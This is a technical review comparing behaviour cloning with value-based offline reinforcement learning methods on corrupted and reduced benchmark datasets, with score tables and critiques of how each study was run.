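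These guarantees give no useful bound when there are more features than samples. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, assuming that only s of the d features matter. If the data cover the best policy, its method's loss from corruption grows with √(sκε) instead of √(dκε), where κ measures the quality of that coverage. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, that is about 32 times smaller. The estimator behind this result is too slow to compute in general. A faster one replaces √ε with ε^(1/4), which raises that factor from 0.01 to 0.1 when ε = 0.0001. Even with the faster estimator, one step of the overall method has no known fast solution.

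Tran and colleagues also find that the usual form of pessimism fails here. Its penalty has to be large enough at every state-action pair for every possible set of relevant features, because the right set is unknown. This makes the penalty so large that the guarantee becomes useless. Their actor-critic method fixes a policy first and needs a pessimistic estimate only of that policy's value at the start.

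Guarantees for Q-learning with wrong next states are recent, even for agents that can collect new data. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) handles false rewards with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gives the first guarantee for Q-learning when both rewards and next states are corrupted.

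### Why wrong rewards often do little harm

The lower bound describes the worst case. In common benchmarks, even completely wrong rewards can be harmless. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced all the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with their negatives. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, pessimistic methods still learned good policies, which often outperformed BC and occasionally outperformed the policies learned from the true rewards.

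They explain this by pessimism combined with the way people collect data. In Hopper, a trajectory ends when the body falls over, so the data contain nothing after a fall. Suppose every reward is zero, γ = 0.99, and a pessimistic method gives any state outside the data a value of −100. An action that leads to a fall ten steps later is then worth about −90, while one that keeps the body hopping among recorded states is worth 0. The policy learns to stay upright, which is most of what the task requires. Bootstrapping, which also spreads errors backwards, here spreads the low value of a fall to the actions that led to it. BC has no such mechanism and copies the movements that led to falls along with the rest.

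Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method can learn a near-optimal policy from wrong rewards if nearly every policy that stays within the data is good. The benefit shrinks when that condition fails. HalfCheetah trajectories all last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data is a poor guide to a policy's quality, and with wrong rewards the methods mostly did no better than BC. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, where many different behaviours stay within the data, wrong rewards generally lowered performance. The effect also varied by method, with CQL failing almost completely on Walker2d with wrong rewards.

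*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that learns from patients' preferences. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all the reward labels were reversed. Cancellation can explain this only until half the labels are reversed, because beyond that the average reward favours the wrong behaviour. The paper suggests that pessimism kept the policy close to its demonstrator, whose aims probably matched the goals of treatment.

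Yang and colleagues had noticed that small random reward errors did little harm, so they made the false rewards up to 30 points in size and tested mainly on medium-replay data, where staying within the data helps less.

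## Do value-based methods fall below imitation on full-size corrupted datasets?

Value-based methods don't generally fall below BC on corrupted full-size datasets, but they often do when the next states are wrong, and some often do when the states are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' corrupted D4RL datasets, described in the previous section.

The researchers altered 30% of the transitions in the medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, one field at a time, and kept the datasets at their published size. They trained every method for 3 million steps with four random seeds. They tested each policy in the unaltered simulator, so the scores measure how the corruption affected training.

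Random and adversarial corruption each have 12 settings, one for each combination of three tasks and four fields. The table shows each method's average normalised score and how much of its clean score it lost. SQL (sparse Q-learning) is an in-sample method related to IQL.

| Method | Random: score | Random: loss | Adversarial: score | Adversarial: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
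| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
| SQL | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

A method can be robust to corruption and still score badly. BC kept nearly all of its clean score under random corruption, but that score was only about 24. EDAC's drop in score implies a clean score of about 75, but under corruption it scored about the same as BC. IQL lost almost a third of its clean score but still did nearly twice as well as BC.

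BC's 0.4% also makes it look slightly more robust than it is, because the average includes the reward and next-state tests, where corruption cannot affect BC. Its three task scores (35.8, 16.0 and 19.5) and their standard deviations are the same in all of those tests, whether the corruption is random or adversarial, so the tests are effectively one measurement of BC on clean data. With random errors in the other two fields, BC's average fell from 23.8 to 21.5 for wrong states and rose to 25.7 for wrong actions. These changes nearly cancel in the overall average. Wrong actions are unlikely to have helped, and the rise is small next to the variation between seeds, which was 7.4 points for clean BC on Walker2d.

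### Which field was wrong

The results are less even when the three tasks are averaged separately for each field. The first number in each cell is for random corruption and the second is for adversarial corruption.

| Wrong field | BC | MSG | EDAC | SQL | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 / 22.9 | 2.1 / 6.7 | 1.0 / 12.4 | 3.3 / 6.1 | 23.7 / 48.3 | 33.5 / 34.4 | 39.4 / 52.2 |
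| Action | 25.7 / 11.6 | 38.3 / 21.9 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 64.1 / 31.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 72.7 / 53.8 |
| Reward | 23.8 / 23.8 | 20.3 / 26.6 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 42.6 / 59.6 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 |
| Next state | 23.8 / 23.8 | 7.2 / −0.3 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 25.0 / 10.7 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 57.6 / 54.0 |

Value-based methods did worst relative to BC when the next states were corrupted, as one would expect, because the next state determines the largest part of the TD target. With random errors, EDAC, MSG, CQL and IQL all scored below BC on average, and SQL was about level with it. IQL fell below BC only because of Hopper, where it scored 1.3 against BC's 19.5, and it was a point or two ahead on the other tasks. With adversarial errors, IQL scored below BC on all three tasks, and Robust IQL was the only value-based method whose average stayed above BC's.

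Wrong actions had the opposite effect, with every value-based method beating BC on average. EDAC scored about the same under random action errors as it did on clean data. Its actor maximises Q-values and has no imitation term, so the policy is not trained directly to copy wrong actions, although they can still distort the Q-function. Adversarial action errors halved BC's score and account for its whole decline from 23.7 to 20.5.

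With corrupted states, EDAC, MSG and SQL nearly collapsed, while CQL and IQL stayed above BC on average. All seven methods scored higher with adversarial state errors than with random ones. The shift that most lowers a trained agent's Q-value is evidently not the one that most harms a new policy's training, so "adversarial" does not mean "worst case" here.

Across the 24 individual settings, MSG scored below BC in 14, EDAC in 13, CQL in 12, SQL in 11, IQL in 6 and Robust IQL in 1. Some of these gaps are under a point, so the counts are approximate.

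Eight of CQL's twelve losses were on HalfCheetah, where it lost in every setting. The other four, on Hopper and Walker2d, came only when the next states were wrong. Value learning has a lead of only nine points on HalfCheetah even with clean data, so moderate damage is enough to put it behind. Houssaini and colleagues list clean medium-replay scores of 36 for BC and 45 for IQL on HalfCheetah, against 30 and 95 on Hopper and 22 and 73 on Walker2d.

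### Imitation that used the rewards

As on clean data, comparing against Decision Transformer (DT) helps show whether bootstrapping is the cause when BC does better. Yang and colleagues ran DT on the same benchmark, where it averaged 46.0 under random corruption and 42.7 under adversarial corruption, both above plain IQL's scores.

DT trains on whole sequences of states, actions and rewards, so a corrupted next state is just a corrupted state in the sequence. With corrupted next states, DT scored 51.1 when the errors were random and 50.2 when they were adversarial. BC scored 23.8 in these tests, and IQL scored 18.6 and 9.3 respectively. The rewards were evidently still good enough for DT to double BC's score, but IQL did not benefit from them through its bootstrapped values. The comparison is imperfect because DT takes several past steps as input, which may help it compensate for a single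 bad state.

No method was a safe choice for all four fields. With random action errors, for example, DT scored 20.7, below BC's 25.7 and IQL's 63.3. A corrupted action can harm DT's training in two ways, as a label and as an input at later steps.

### Other data and heavier damage

The medium-expert datasets give BC better behaviour to copy. When Yang and colleagues repeated the random-corruption test on them, they found a narrower gap:

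| Wrong field | BC | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 70.2 | −1.2 | 21.5 | 55.1 | 85.7 |
| Action | 67.0 | 39.1 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 99.7 |
| Reward | 70.1 | 29.2 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Next state | 70.1 | 10.4 | 54.2 | 83.5 | 96.5 |
| Average | 69.3 | 19.4 | 64.2 | 81.5 | 95.3 |

CQL now scored lower than BC on average, and EDAC much lower. Corrupted states now hurt IQL most, rather than corrupted next states. This may be because IQL learns by weighted imitation. If corrupted next states make the weights almost meaningless, IQL still copies data that are half expert, whereas on medium-replay data it would copy mostly poor behaviour. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

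Doubling the size of the errors, on Walker2d and Hopper only, lowered BC's score to 16.8 under random corruption and 13.9 under adversarial corruption. IQL still scored 46.6 and 20.8, respectively. Under adversarial corruption, EDAC (8.0), SQL (8.7) and MSG (10.7) fell below BC.

In AntMaze, BC scores close to zero even on clean data, so corruption could barely lower its score. Yang and colleagues altered 20% of the transitions in four of these maze datasets, with smaller shifts to the states and next states. BC, DT and EDAC scored 0.0, CQL 5.2, IQL 19.4 and Robust IQL 34.5. For the same mazes with clean data, Houssaini and colleagues list scores of 0 or 1 for BC and an average of 53 for IQL. IQL therefore lost well over half its score but still did far better than BC, because copying undirected behaviour does not solve a maze. Wrong rewards also hurt IQL far more than they did in locomotion.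 It averaged about 6 with wrong rewards and 49 with wrong actions. The true reward in these tasks only marks reaching the goal, so large false rewards can easily outweigh it.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark corrupts the two stored copies of each state independently. The stated reason is that TD code usually loads four-part transitions into memory, where any part can be corrupted independently. If a sensor fails during recording, however, the bad reading enters both copies, and BC trains on one of them. BC would then no longer keep its full score under next-state corruption. The loss might be modest, since BC dropped only about two points with random state errors.

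Robust IQL's lead is also probably overstated, because it was tuned for each task and corrupted field, whereas plain IQL kept the same two main settings throughout. The lead over BC is so large (60.0 against 23.7) that tuning alone probably doesn't explain it, but the lead over IQL is less certain. Jiawei Xu and colleagues later reran the full-size tasks and also tested much smaller datasets.

### When every field is wrong at once

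A different group, Yang and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China, tested TRACER on the same three medium-replay datasets, again with 30% corruption and four seeds. With one field corrupted at a time, TRACER averaged 61.1 under random corruption and 58.1 under adversarial corruption, one or two points more than Robust IQL. It beat BC in all 24 settings, though by only 0.4 points on HalfCheetah with adversarially corrupted next states. The BC scores match those of the first benchmark exactly, so they add no independent evidence about imitation.

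The new evidence is a test that corrupts all four fields at once:

| Method | Average score, all four fields corrupted |
|---|---|
| EDAC | 0.7 |
| CQL | 4.7 |
| UWMSG | 7.1 |
| MSG | 7.5 |
| BC | 16.0 |
| IQL | 18.3 |
| Robust IQL | 20.3 |
| TRACER | 24.5 |

On these datasets, four value-based methods did much worse than BC. IQL beat BC by only 2.3 points, and that lead is hard to trust because IQL's random-corruption score on Hopper alone has an error margin of 15.3. On Walker2d with random corruption, BC scored slightly higher than IQL, 13.8 to 12.4.

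This test suits BC, which needs only the state and the action to be correct. If the researchers chose the corrupted 30% separately for each field, as the first benchmark's mixed test did, 49% of transitions have a correct state and action, but only 24% (0.7⁴) are correct in all four fields. In the earlier mixed test, with 10% or 20% corruption per field, CQL nearly matched IQL. More transitions were intact there (66% and 41%), which may explain why CQL did so much better.

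Both groups ran UWMSG on the random single-field settings. The first reported an average of 34.0 and the second 27.5. That 6.5-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods in these tables, which gives a rough idea of how far to trust small gaps.

### Changing the optimiser

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, left IQL's losses alone and changed how training minimises one of them. They suspected that corruption leads training to "sharp" solutions, where the loss is low only for almost exactly the learned weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flatter ones in two steps:

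1. It moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. It computes the gradient at that worse point and uses it to update the original weights.

Xu and Chen applied this only to the V(s) network. They used three seeds and the three medium-replay datasets, with 30% corruption of either the states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards. They did not corrupt next states or include BC.

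| Method | Random: standard training | Random: sharpness-aware | Adversarial: standard training | Adversarial: sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| Robust IQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

IQL improved in all 12 settings, but Robust IQL got worse in four of its 12, so the technique does not reliably help every method. Without next-state errors, Robust IQL had no advantage over plain IQL under random corruption, which fits the earlier finding that its Huber loss matters most for rewards and next states.

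The nearest available comparison with BC comes from the first benchmark, where BC scored 33.4 and IQL 21.4 on HalfCheetah with random state errors. Xu and Chen got 21.0 from IQL in the same setting and raised it to 33.3 with the new optimiser, about level with BC. In a separate test with Robust IQL on this dataset, applying the technique to the V-network raised the average score from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying it to the Q-networks or the policy alone lowered the score to about 23. The best ρ varied by task, between 0.1 and 1.0 in the main results.

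### Two tests that use "corruption" differently

*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) uses "data corruption" to mean poor exploration in otherwise accurate data, which this report calls suboptimal data. It addresses the last step of methods like IQL, where the policy copies recorded actions under a squared loss. Distant actions distort this loss, just as extreme targets distort the Q-function's loss. CAWR replaces the squared loss with losses that limit the influence of these actions, such as the absolute value or Huber loss, and samples high-advantage transitions more often when training the policy.

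The tests included BC and covered the medium, medium-expert and expert locomotion data with three seeds. Averaged over the nine datasets, the full method scored 93.9 and BC 83.3. BC won on the expert data for HalfCheetah (94.2 against 90.9) and, narrowly, for Hopper. Hu reports the highest score reached so far during training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate widely and requires a simulator to find the best moment to stop. Scores also depended heavily on the settings. On Hopper medium data, one of Hu's new losses scored from 30 to 96 depending on the sampling rule, while BC scored 61.8. The argument about distant actions should also apply to falsely recorded ones, but Hu did not test those.

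Houssaini and colleagues tested DriftQL and ReBRAC on OGBench data in which random actions replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the collected ones. The tasks were moving a single cube and steering a four-legged robot through a large maze. DriftQL did best on the cube task at every corruption level. In the maze, ReBRAC was ahead at 20% and 30%, and DriftQL was ahead at 40%.

They describe the change as a modification of the rule for collecting data. The description doesn't make clear whether the robot carried out the random actions. If it did, the data are suboptimal, not corrupted. The discussion of this test does not mention BC, which would have been a weak baseline anyway. On the clean versions of the two tasks, BC succeeded in 3% of attempts with the cube and 0% in the maze, while DriftQL and ReBRAC both succeeded in more than 90%.

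## What happens when the data are both few and corrupted?

Value-based methods can score below BC on data that are both few and corrupted, depending on the task and the method. Most of the evidence comes from one paper. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) corrupted nine datasets, most of them small, and trained eight methods on each. Averaged over every setting with random corruption, BC scored 31.1 and Robust IQL, the best value-based method, scored 29.3. Robust IQL clearly beat BC on locomotion and kitchen tasks, and its overall deficit comes entirely from expert data for a robot hand.

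### The nine datasets

| Group | Share kept | Transitions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 10% | HalfCheetah 20,000; Walker2d 27,937; Hopper 32,921 | 20; 109; 204 |
| Kitchen, human demonstrations | All | complete 3,680; partial and mixed 136,950 each | 19; 613 each |
| Adroit robot hand, expert | 1% | door, hammer and relocate 10,000 each | 50 each |

Two of the Kitchen datasets are several times larger than the others, so "small" describes the collection only loosely.

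Xu and colleagues altered 30% of the states, actions or rewards, one field at a time, with the same kinds of random and adversarial noise as in the full-size benchmark. Three fields on nine datasets make 27 settings for each kind of noise, and they ran four seeds per setting. The paper lists a single transition count for each reduced dataset, so the seeds probably all used the same subset of trajectories. If so, the reported margins don't account for how results vary with the choice of trajectories. That variation could matter on HalfCheetah, where the subset contains only 20 of 202 trajectories.

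BC ignores rewards, so its average score of 38.9 with corrupted rewards is also its clean score. Corrupted states lowered that average to 27.7, and corrupted actions lowered it to 26.7. The paper's tables contain no clean scores on the reduced datasets for the other methods, so they don't show how much of the harm to those methods came from corruption and how much came from having little data.

### Scores by task group

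The first number in each cell is for random corruption and the second is for adversarial corruption. The group averages are calculated from the paper's scores for each task.

| Group | BC | CQL | UWMSG | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 9.1 / 8.3 | 7.9 / 7.7 | 10.6 / 13.1 | 13.7 / 12.1 | 21.2 / 20.2 | 28.0 / 25.7 |
| Kitchen | 25.3 / 22.0 | 3.6 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 35.4 / 31.4 | 33.6 / 30.4 | 47.3 / 46.4 |
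| Adroit expert | 58.9 / 46.1 | −0.1 / −0.1 | −0.1 / −0.1 | 38.9 / 46.8 | 80.6 / 74.6 | 98.2 / 90.7 |
| All | 31.1 / 25.5 | 3.8 / 3.0 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 29.3 / 30.1 | 45.1 / 41.7 | 57.8 / 54.3 |

Under random corruption, Robust IQL scored higher than BC in 16 of the 27 settings. It scored lower in all nine Adroit settings, and by margins well within the noise on Hopper with corrupted states (15.5 against 16.4) and Walker2d with corrupted rewards (9.6 against 9.7). Across the 18 settings outside Adroit, Robust IQL averaged 24.6 and BC averaged 17.2.

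If the reported margins are standard deviations over four seeds and the settings are independent, the overall gap of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.2 points and could be due to chance. Under the same assumptions, the 20-point gap on Adroit has a standard error of about 3.5 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Robust IQL's lead over BC under adversarial corruption is just as uneven. About four fifths of it comes from the three Adroit tasks with adversarial actions, where BC fell to an average of 8.3 while Robust IQL averaged 42.4. Over the nine datasets, the two methods were nearly level when the states were corrupted (31.2 for BC and 32.0 for Robust IQL) and when the rewards were corrupted (38.9 and 39.2).

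CQL and UWMSG averaged close to zero, mainly because they failed completely on Adroit and Kitchen. On locomotion, UWMSG did slightly better than BC, while CQL's results varied by task. CQL averaged 20.0 on HalfCheetah with random corruption, compared with 1.7 for BC, but only about 2 on Hopper, compared with 18 for BC.

### Why Robust IQL lost on the robot hand

The Adroit data come from an expert, and the theory for expert data favours BC because imitating an expert already gives a policy close to the best possible. Results on large, clean datasets are consistent with this. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) tested a library of offline methods on the full, uncorrupted versions of the same three datasets. BC averaged 113.2 and plain IQL 113.8, so value learning made almost no difference.

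On the reduced and corrupted data, IQL's value estimates could make the policy worse. If wrong states or rewards make the estimates arbitrary, some good demonstrations get a low weight and the policy learns from fewer of them, which matters more when the dataset has only 50 trajectories. BC weights every demonstration equally, which is the right choice when they are all good. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Robust IQL's drop to 39.1 on Adroit with wrong rewards, where BC still scored 69.7, as it did on clean data.

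Small size alone does not explain the loss. On kitchen-complete, the smallest of the nine datasets with 3,680 transitions, Robust IQL averaged 36.8 under random corruption, about twice BC's 18.5. Fu and colleagues designed that dataset to be easy for imitation, since every demonstration performs all the required subtasks in order.

Robust IQL scored 52.8 and BC 36.0, but value learning probably did not produce this lead. A perfect run in the kitchen earns about 4 points, while the false rewards were up to 30 points in size, so the learned values are unlikely to have held much useful information. The lead may come from another difference between the methods, such as the form of the policy or how each one guards against overfitting.

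Xu and colleagues also tested other datasets of about 20,000 transitions, but did not include BC in those tests. Robust IQL averaged 35.1 and Decision Transformer 34.8 with 2% of the medium locomotion data, and 27.6 and 32.3 with 2% of the expert locomotion data. On the expert data for Hopper with wrong rewards, Robust IQL scored 89.5, the best of the four methods tested and 40 points above Decision Transformer. Robust IQL therefore does not always fall far behind on expert data.

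### One wrong state damages two transitions

The full-size benchmark corrupted the two stored copies of each state independently, which protected BC from wrong next states. Xu and colleagues store whole trajectories instead:

state 0, action 0, reward 0, state 1, action 1, reward 1, state 2, …

State 1 now appears only once. If it is corrupted, a TD method gets a wrong next state in one transition and a wrong starting state in the following one, and BC has to learn action 1 from the corrupted state. The study therefore does not test next-state corruption separately.

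Corrupted states still harm TD more than BC. If 30% of the states are wrong, 30% of BC's training examples have a wrong input, but about 51% of the transitions TD learns from (1 − 0.7²) have a wrong state at one or both ends.

The locomotion scores at full size are consistent with this. With random state errors, Robust IQL averaged 39.4 in the earlier benchmark, 33.5 when Xu and Chen altered only the starting state of each transition, and 22.7 when Xu and colleagues stored whole trajectories. BC scored higher with whole trajectories (26.2) than in the earlier benchmark (21.5). Storage is probably not the only cause of Robust IQL's drop, because its scores also fell from the earlier benchmark by 20% with wrong actions and 14% with wrong rewards, where storage makes no difference. The drop with wrong states was larger, at 42%.

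### The same tasks at full size

Xu and colleagues repeated the random-corruption test on the complete locomotion datasets, which contain 202,000 to 402,000 transitions. Comparing these results with those from the 10% datasets shows the effect of size more directly than the Adroit or Kitchen results do, because the tasks, code and kind of corruption are the same.

| Method | Full data | 10% of the data | Share of score lost |
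|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 26.6 | 9.1 | 66% |
| CQL | 31.0 | 7.9 | 74% |
| UWMSG | 35.6 | 10.6 | 70% |
| Robust IQL | 47.0 | 13.7 | 71% |
| Decision Transformer | 48.9 | 21.2 | 57% |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 53.3 | 28.0 | 47% |

The value-based methods lost only a slightly larger share of their scores than BC did. Robust IQL's lead over BC shrank from 20 points to less than 5. CQL was the only value-based method to go from above BC to below it. So on mixed-quality locomotion data, shrinking a corrupted dataset greatly reduced the advantage of value learning over imitation, but generally didn't make value learning worse than imitation.

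At full size, Robust IQL and UWMSG both did worse than BC when the states were wrong, which the average does not show. They scored 22.7 and 8.2 against BC's 26.2, even though neither a small dataset nor expert behaviour put them at a disadvantage. Wrong states stored as whole trajectories therefore seem to push these methods below BC more reliably than small dataset size does.

Xu and colleagues also tested intermediate dataset sizes, using 20% and 50% of the locomotion data and 5% and 10% of the Adroit data. All the methods improved with more data, and Robust IQL caught up with Decision Transformer only on the larger datasets.

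### CQL also scores near zero on clean robot-hand data

CQL scored between −0.3 and 0.2 on Adroit in every setting, but these scores don't show that small or corrupted data caused the failure. Xu and colleagues built their baselines on the CORL library, whose version of CQL fails on these tasks even with the full million clean transitions. With that data, Tarasov and colleagues got −0.32 for the door, 0.26 for the hammer and −0.30 for relocating the ball.

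The original CQL code does much better, scoring 101.5, 86.7 and 95.0 when Fu and colleagues ran it on clean expert data for the same tasks. CQL's near-zero Adroit scores in the small-data study therefore don't show the effect of corruption, since the same implementation would have scored about zero without it. The failure lowers CQL's overall average, which makes the gap to BC look much larger than it is on locomotion, where CQL scored 7.9 and BC scored 9.1.

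Tarasov and colleagues describe CQL as extremely sensitive to its settings and to details of the code. They had to tune it heavily for each group of tasks, and the settings from the original version sometimes worked badly in theirs, with Adroit as one example. The results on a small clean dataset, 5,000 transitions of a person turning a pen with the robot hand, show how far this can change the ranking:

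| Who ran the test | BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| An and colleagues | 25.8 | 35.2 |
| Tarasov and colleagues | 71.0 | 13.7 |

Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL was the only method to beat BC on Adroit's human demonstrations. An and colleagues could not fully reproduce those results: their CQL score on this dataset was 35.2, compared with the published 55.8. BC's score also varied almost threefold between the groups, so a single comparison of BC and CQL on such a dataset is weak evidence for either method.

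UWMSG's zeros on Adroit also call for caution, because ensemble methods may be hard to get working on this robot hand. SAC-N, another ensemble method, scored about zero on two of the three tasks and 25 on the third when Tarasov and colleagues trained it on the full clean expert data.

The cause of CQL's collapse on Kitchen is less clear. In Fu and colleagues' results, CQL beat BC on all three clean Kitchen datasets, scoring 43.8, 49.8 and 51.0 against 33.8, 33.8 and 47.5. Tarasov and colleagues did not include Kitchen in their benchmark, so there is no clean score from the same code. Corruption may have caused the collapse, or the implementation may have failed again.

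Robust IQL is therefore the fairest representative of value learning in this study. IQL methods work on clean Adroit data, so Robust IQL scoring 20 points below BC is evidence that few and corrupted data can hurt value learning.

### Robust Decision Transformer

Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions given a target return, beat BC by 14 points under random corruption and Robust IQL by 16. Xu and colleagues then made three additions to it and called the result Robust Decision Transformer:

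1. Embedding dropout randomly switches off some of the numbers that represent each input inside the network, so that the policy depends less on any one of them. The researchers had found that removing entire states from the input lost too much information.
2. Gaussian weighting reduces the influence of labels that the network predicts badly, since a false label usually leaves a larger error than a true one. The weight is exp(−β × error²). With β = 1, an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gets a weight of 0.02.
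3. Iterative correction starts halfway through training. It replaces actions or rewards whose prediction errors are far above average with the network's own predictions, and recalculates the returns if a reward changed. In a test with wrong actions, 80% to 90% of the records that it flagged at that point really were corrupted.

The network also predicts rewards, unlike the original version. The weighting seems to have helped most, and it also raised BC's average from 31.1 to 33.7.

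The weighting and the correction suit imitation because its labels stay fixed. TD's targets change during training, so a large error may come from a corrupted record or from a value estimate that is still inaccurate.

Robust Decision Transformer does not correct corrupted states. States have many more dimensions than actions (60 versus 9 in Kitchen), and trying to predict and correct them lowered performance on the Kitchen and Adroit tasks.

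### Does the advantage come from avoiding bootstrapping?

Decision Transformer differs from Robust IQL in its input as well as its lack of bootstrapping. It uses the last 20 steps, while BC and Robust IQL use only the current state. If 30% of the states are corrupted, a 20-step history still contains about 14 correct ones.

Xu and colleagues tested which parts of Decision Transformer mattered. On Kitchen tasks, a longer history helped and the target return mattered less, while on locomotion the target return mattered more. Larger networks helped on both. So on Kitchen, Decision Transformer was probably doing behaviour cloning with a history as input. The same may be true on Adroit expert data, where nearly all the demonstrations are good and the return is little help in choosing which to copy. If so, its 22-point lead over BC there comes from its history and its network, and is not evidence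 against value learning.

Omori and colleagues found that on clean data with sparse rewards, a small standard network trained on the best trajectories matched Decision Transformer. This suggests that a transformer is unnecessary when the inputs are correct, but it doesn't show whether a history of earlier inputs helps when some of them are wrong.

Xu and colleagues also gave Robust IQL and UWMSG the same transformer for their policies and kept their value networks unchanged. Robust IQL improved considerably, especially on Adroit, but still did worse than Robust Decision Transformer. UWMSG did not improve, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning Q-values. A better policy network may follow UWMSG's misleading values more closely, whereas it makes Robust IQL a better imitator even if the weights are poor.

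Robust IQL therefore did worse than Decision Transformer partly because it used an ordinary policy network. The network does not explain why Robust IQL also did worse than BC, because BC used a simple network without a history too. A behaviour-cloning policy with the same transformer but no returns as input would have been a useful control on Adroit, since comparing it with the improved Robust IQL would isolate the effect of the value-based weights.

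### Tuning, training time and the researchers' interests

Xu and colleagues tuned Robust Decision Transformer separately for each task group and corrupted field, with the constant β for actions ranging from 0.1 to 30. They also corrected only actions when the actions were wrong and only rewards when the rewards were wrong. As with Robust IQL's settings in the earlier benchmark, these choices require knowing which field is faulty, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

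The paper doesn't describe a similar search for the baselines. Robust IQL's settings were chosen in the earlier benchmark for full-size locomotion and maze datasets, and they may not suit a robot hand task with 50 demonstrations. Better settings might have narrowed the gap on Adroit, particularly a lower weighting strength, which would make the method behave more like BC.

The short training time favoured BC on the full datasets. Xu and colleagues trained BC and the value-based methods for 1 million updates, compared with 3 million in the earlier benchmark. Robust IQL's learning curve shows that it was probably still improving when training ended, and its full-size average of 47.0 is well below the 60.9 in the earlier benchmark for the same three fields. BC scored 26.6, slightly more than the earlier 23.7. Robust IQL's true lead at full size is therefore probably larger than 20 points, and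 cutting the data to 10% would have reduced it by more than was measured.

Xu and colleagues found that 1 million updates were enough for Robust IQL to converge on the small datasets. That might be too many for a dataset of 10,000 transitions, since Q-learning on 1% of the Atari data broke down under repeated training. Xu and colleagues report no Adroit scores for shorter training that would settle the question.

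The researchers had an interest in showing that Decision Transformer and their improved version of it work well, but less reason to favour BC over Robust IQL. Three of them, including both lead authors, had helped to develop Robust IQL, so they knew how to run it. The comparison between BC and Robust IQL is probably less biased than the comparison of either with the new method.

### Later tests

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same small datasets to test a way of repairing corrupted data before training. One diffusion model learns to detect corrupted records. A second is trained on the records that look clean, then rebuilds the rest from the steps before and after them. Any offline method can then train on the repaired data.

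The table gives averages over the three Adroit tasks with random state errors. Liu and colleagues did not test BC, but in Xu and colleagues' study it scored 57.8 on the corrupted version of these datasets and 69.7 on the clean version.

| Method | Corrupted data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| IQL | 40.2 | 52.0 |
| Robust IQL | 38.1 | 64.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 84.7 | 95.4 |

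After the repair, Robust IQL closed most of the gap between its corrupted score and BC's clean score, so wrong states seem to account for much of its deficit on this task group. CQL still scored zero, as one would expect if the implementation is at fault. Plain IQL also scored below BC on the corrupted data, so the loss on Adroit was not specific to the robust version.

Deleting the bad records is a less effective remedy. Liu and colleagues found that it did not fully restore performance on the locomotion data, particularly with the 10% datasets. If 30% of the states are wrong, deleting every transition that contains one leaves about half the data. Decision Transformer could not use the incomplete trajectories.

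In another experiment, the states, actions and rewards of the same 30% of steps were corrupted together. With random noise on Adroit, Robust IQL averaged 55.2 and Decision Transformer only 32.0, the reverse of the usual ranking. With adversarial noise, Decision Transformer was far ahead again, by 75.4 to 32.2. Robust IQL's 55.2 is also higher than the 38.1 it averaged with only the states corrupted, although the data were worse. The error margins on individual Adroit tasks are often above 10 points, so chance may explain some of these reversals.

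Liu and colleagues' paper shares three authors with the original study and repeats many of its scores, including Robust IQL's under random state errors, so it is not an independent replication. Xu and Chen are a separate group, but they tested neither BC nor small datasets. No separate group appears to have repeated the comparison between BC and value-based methods on small corrupted datasets.
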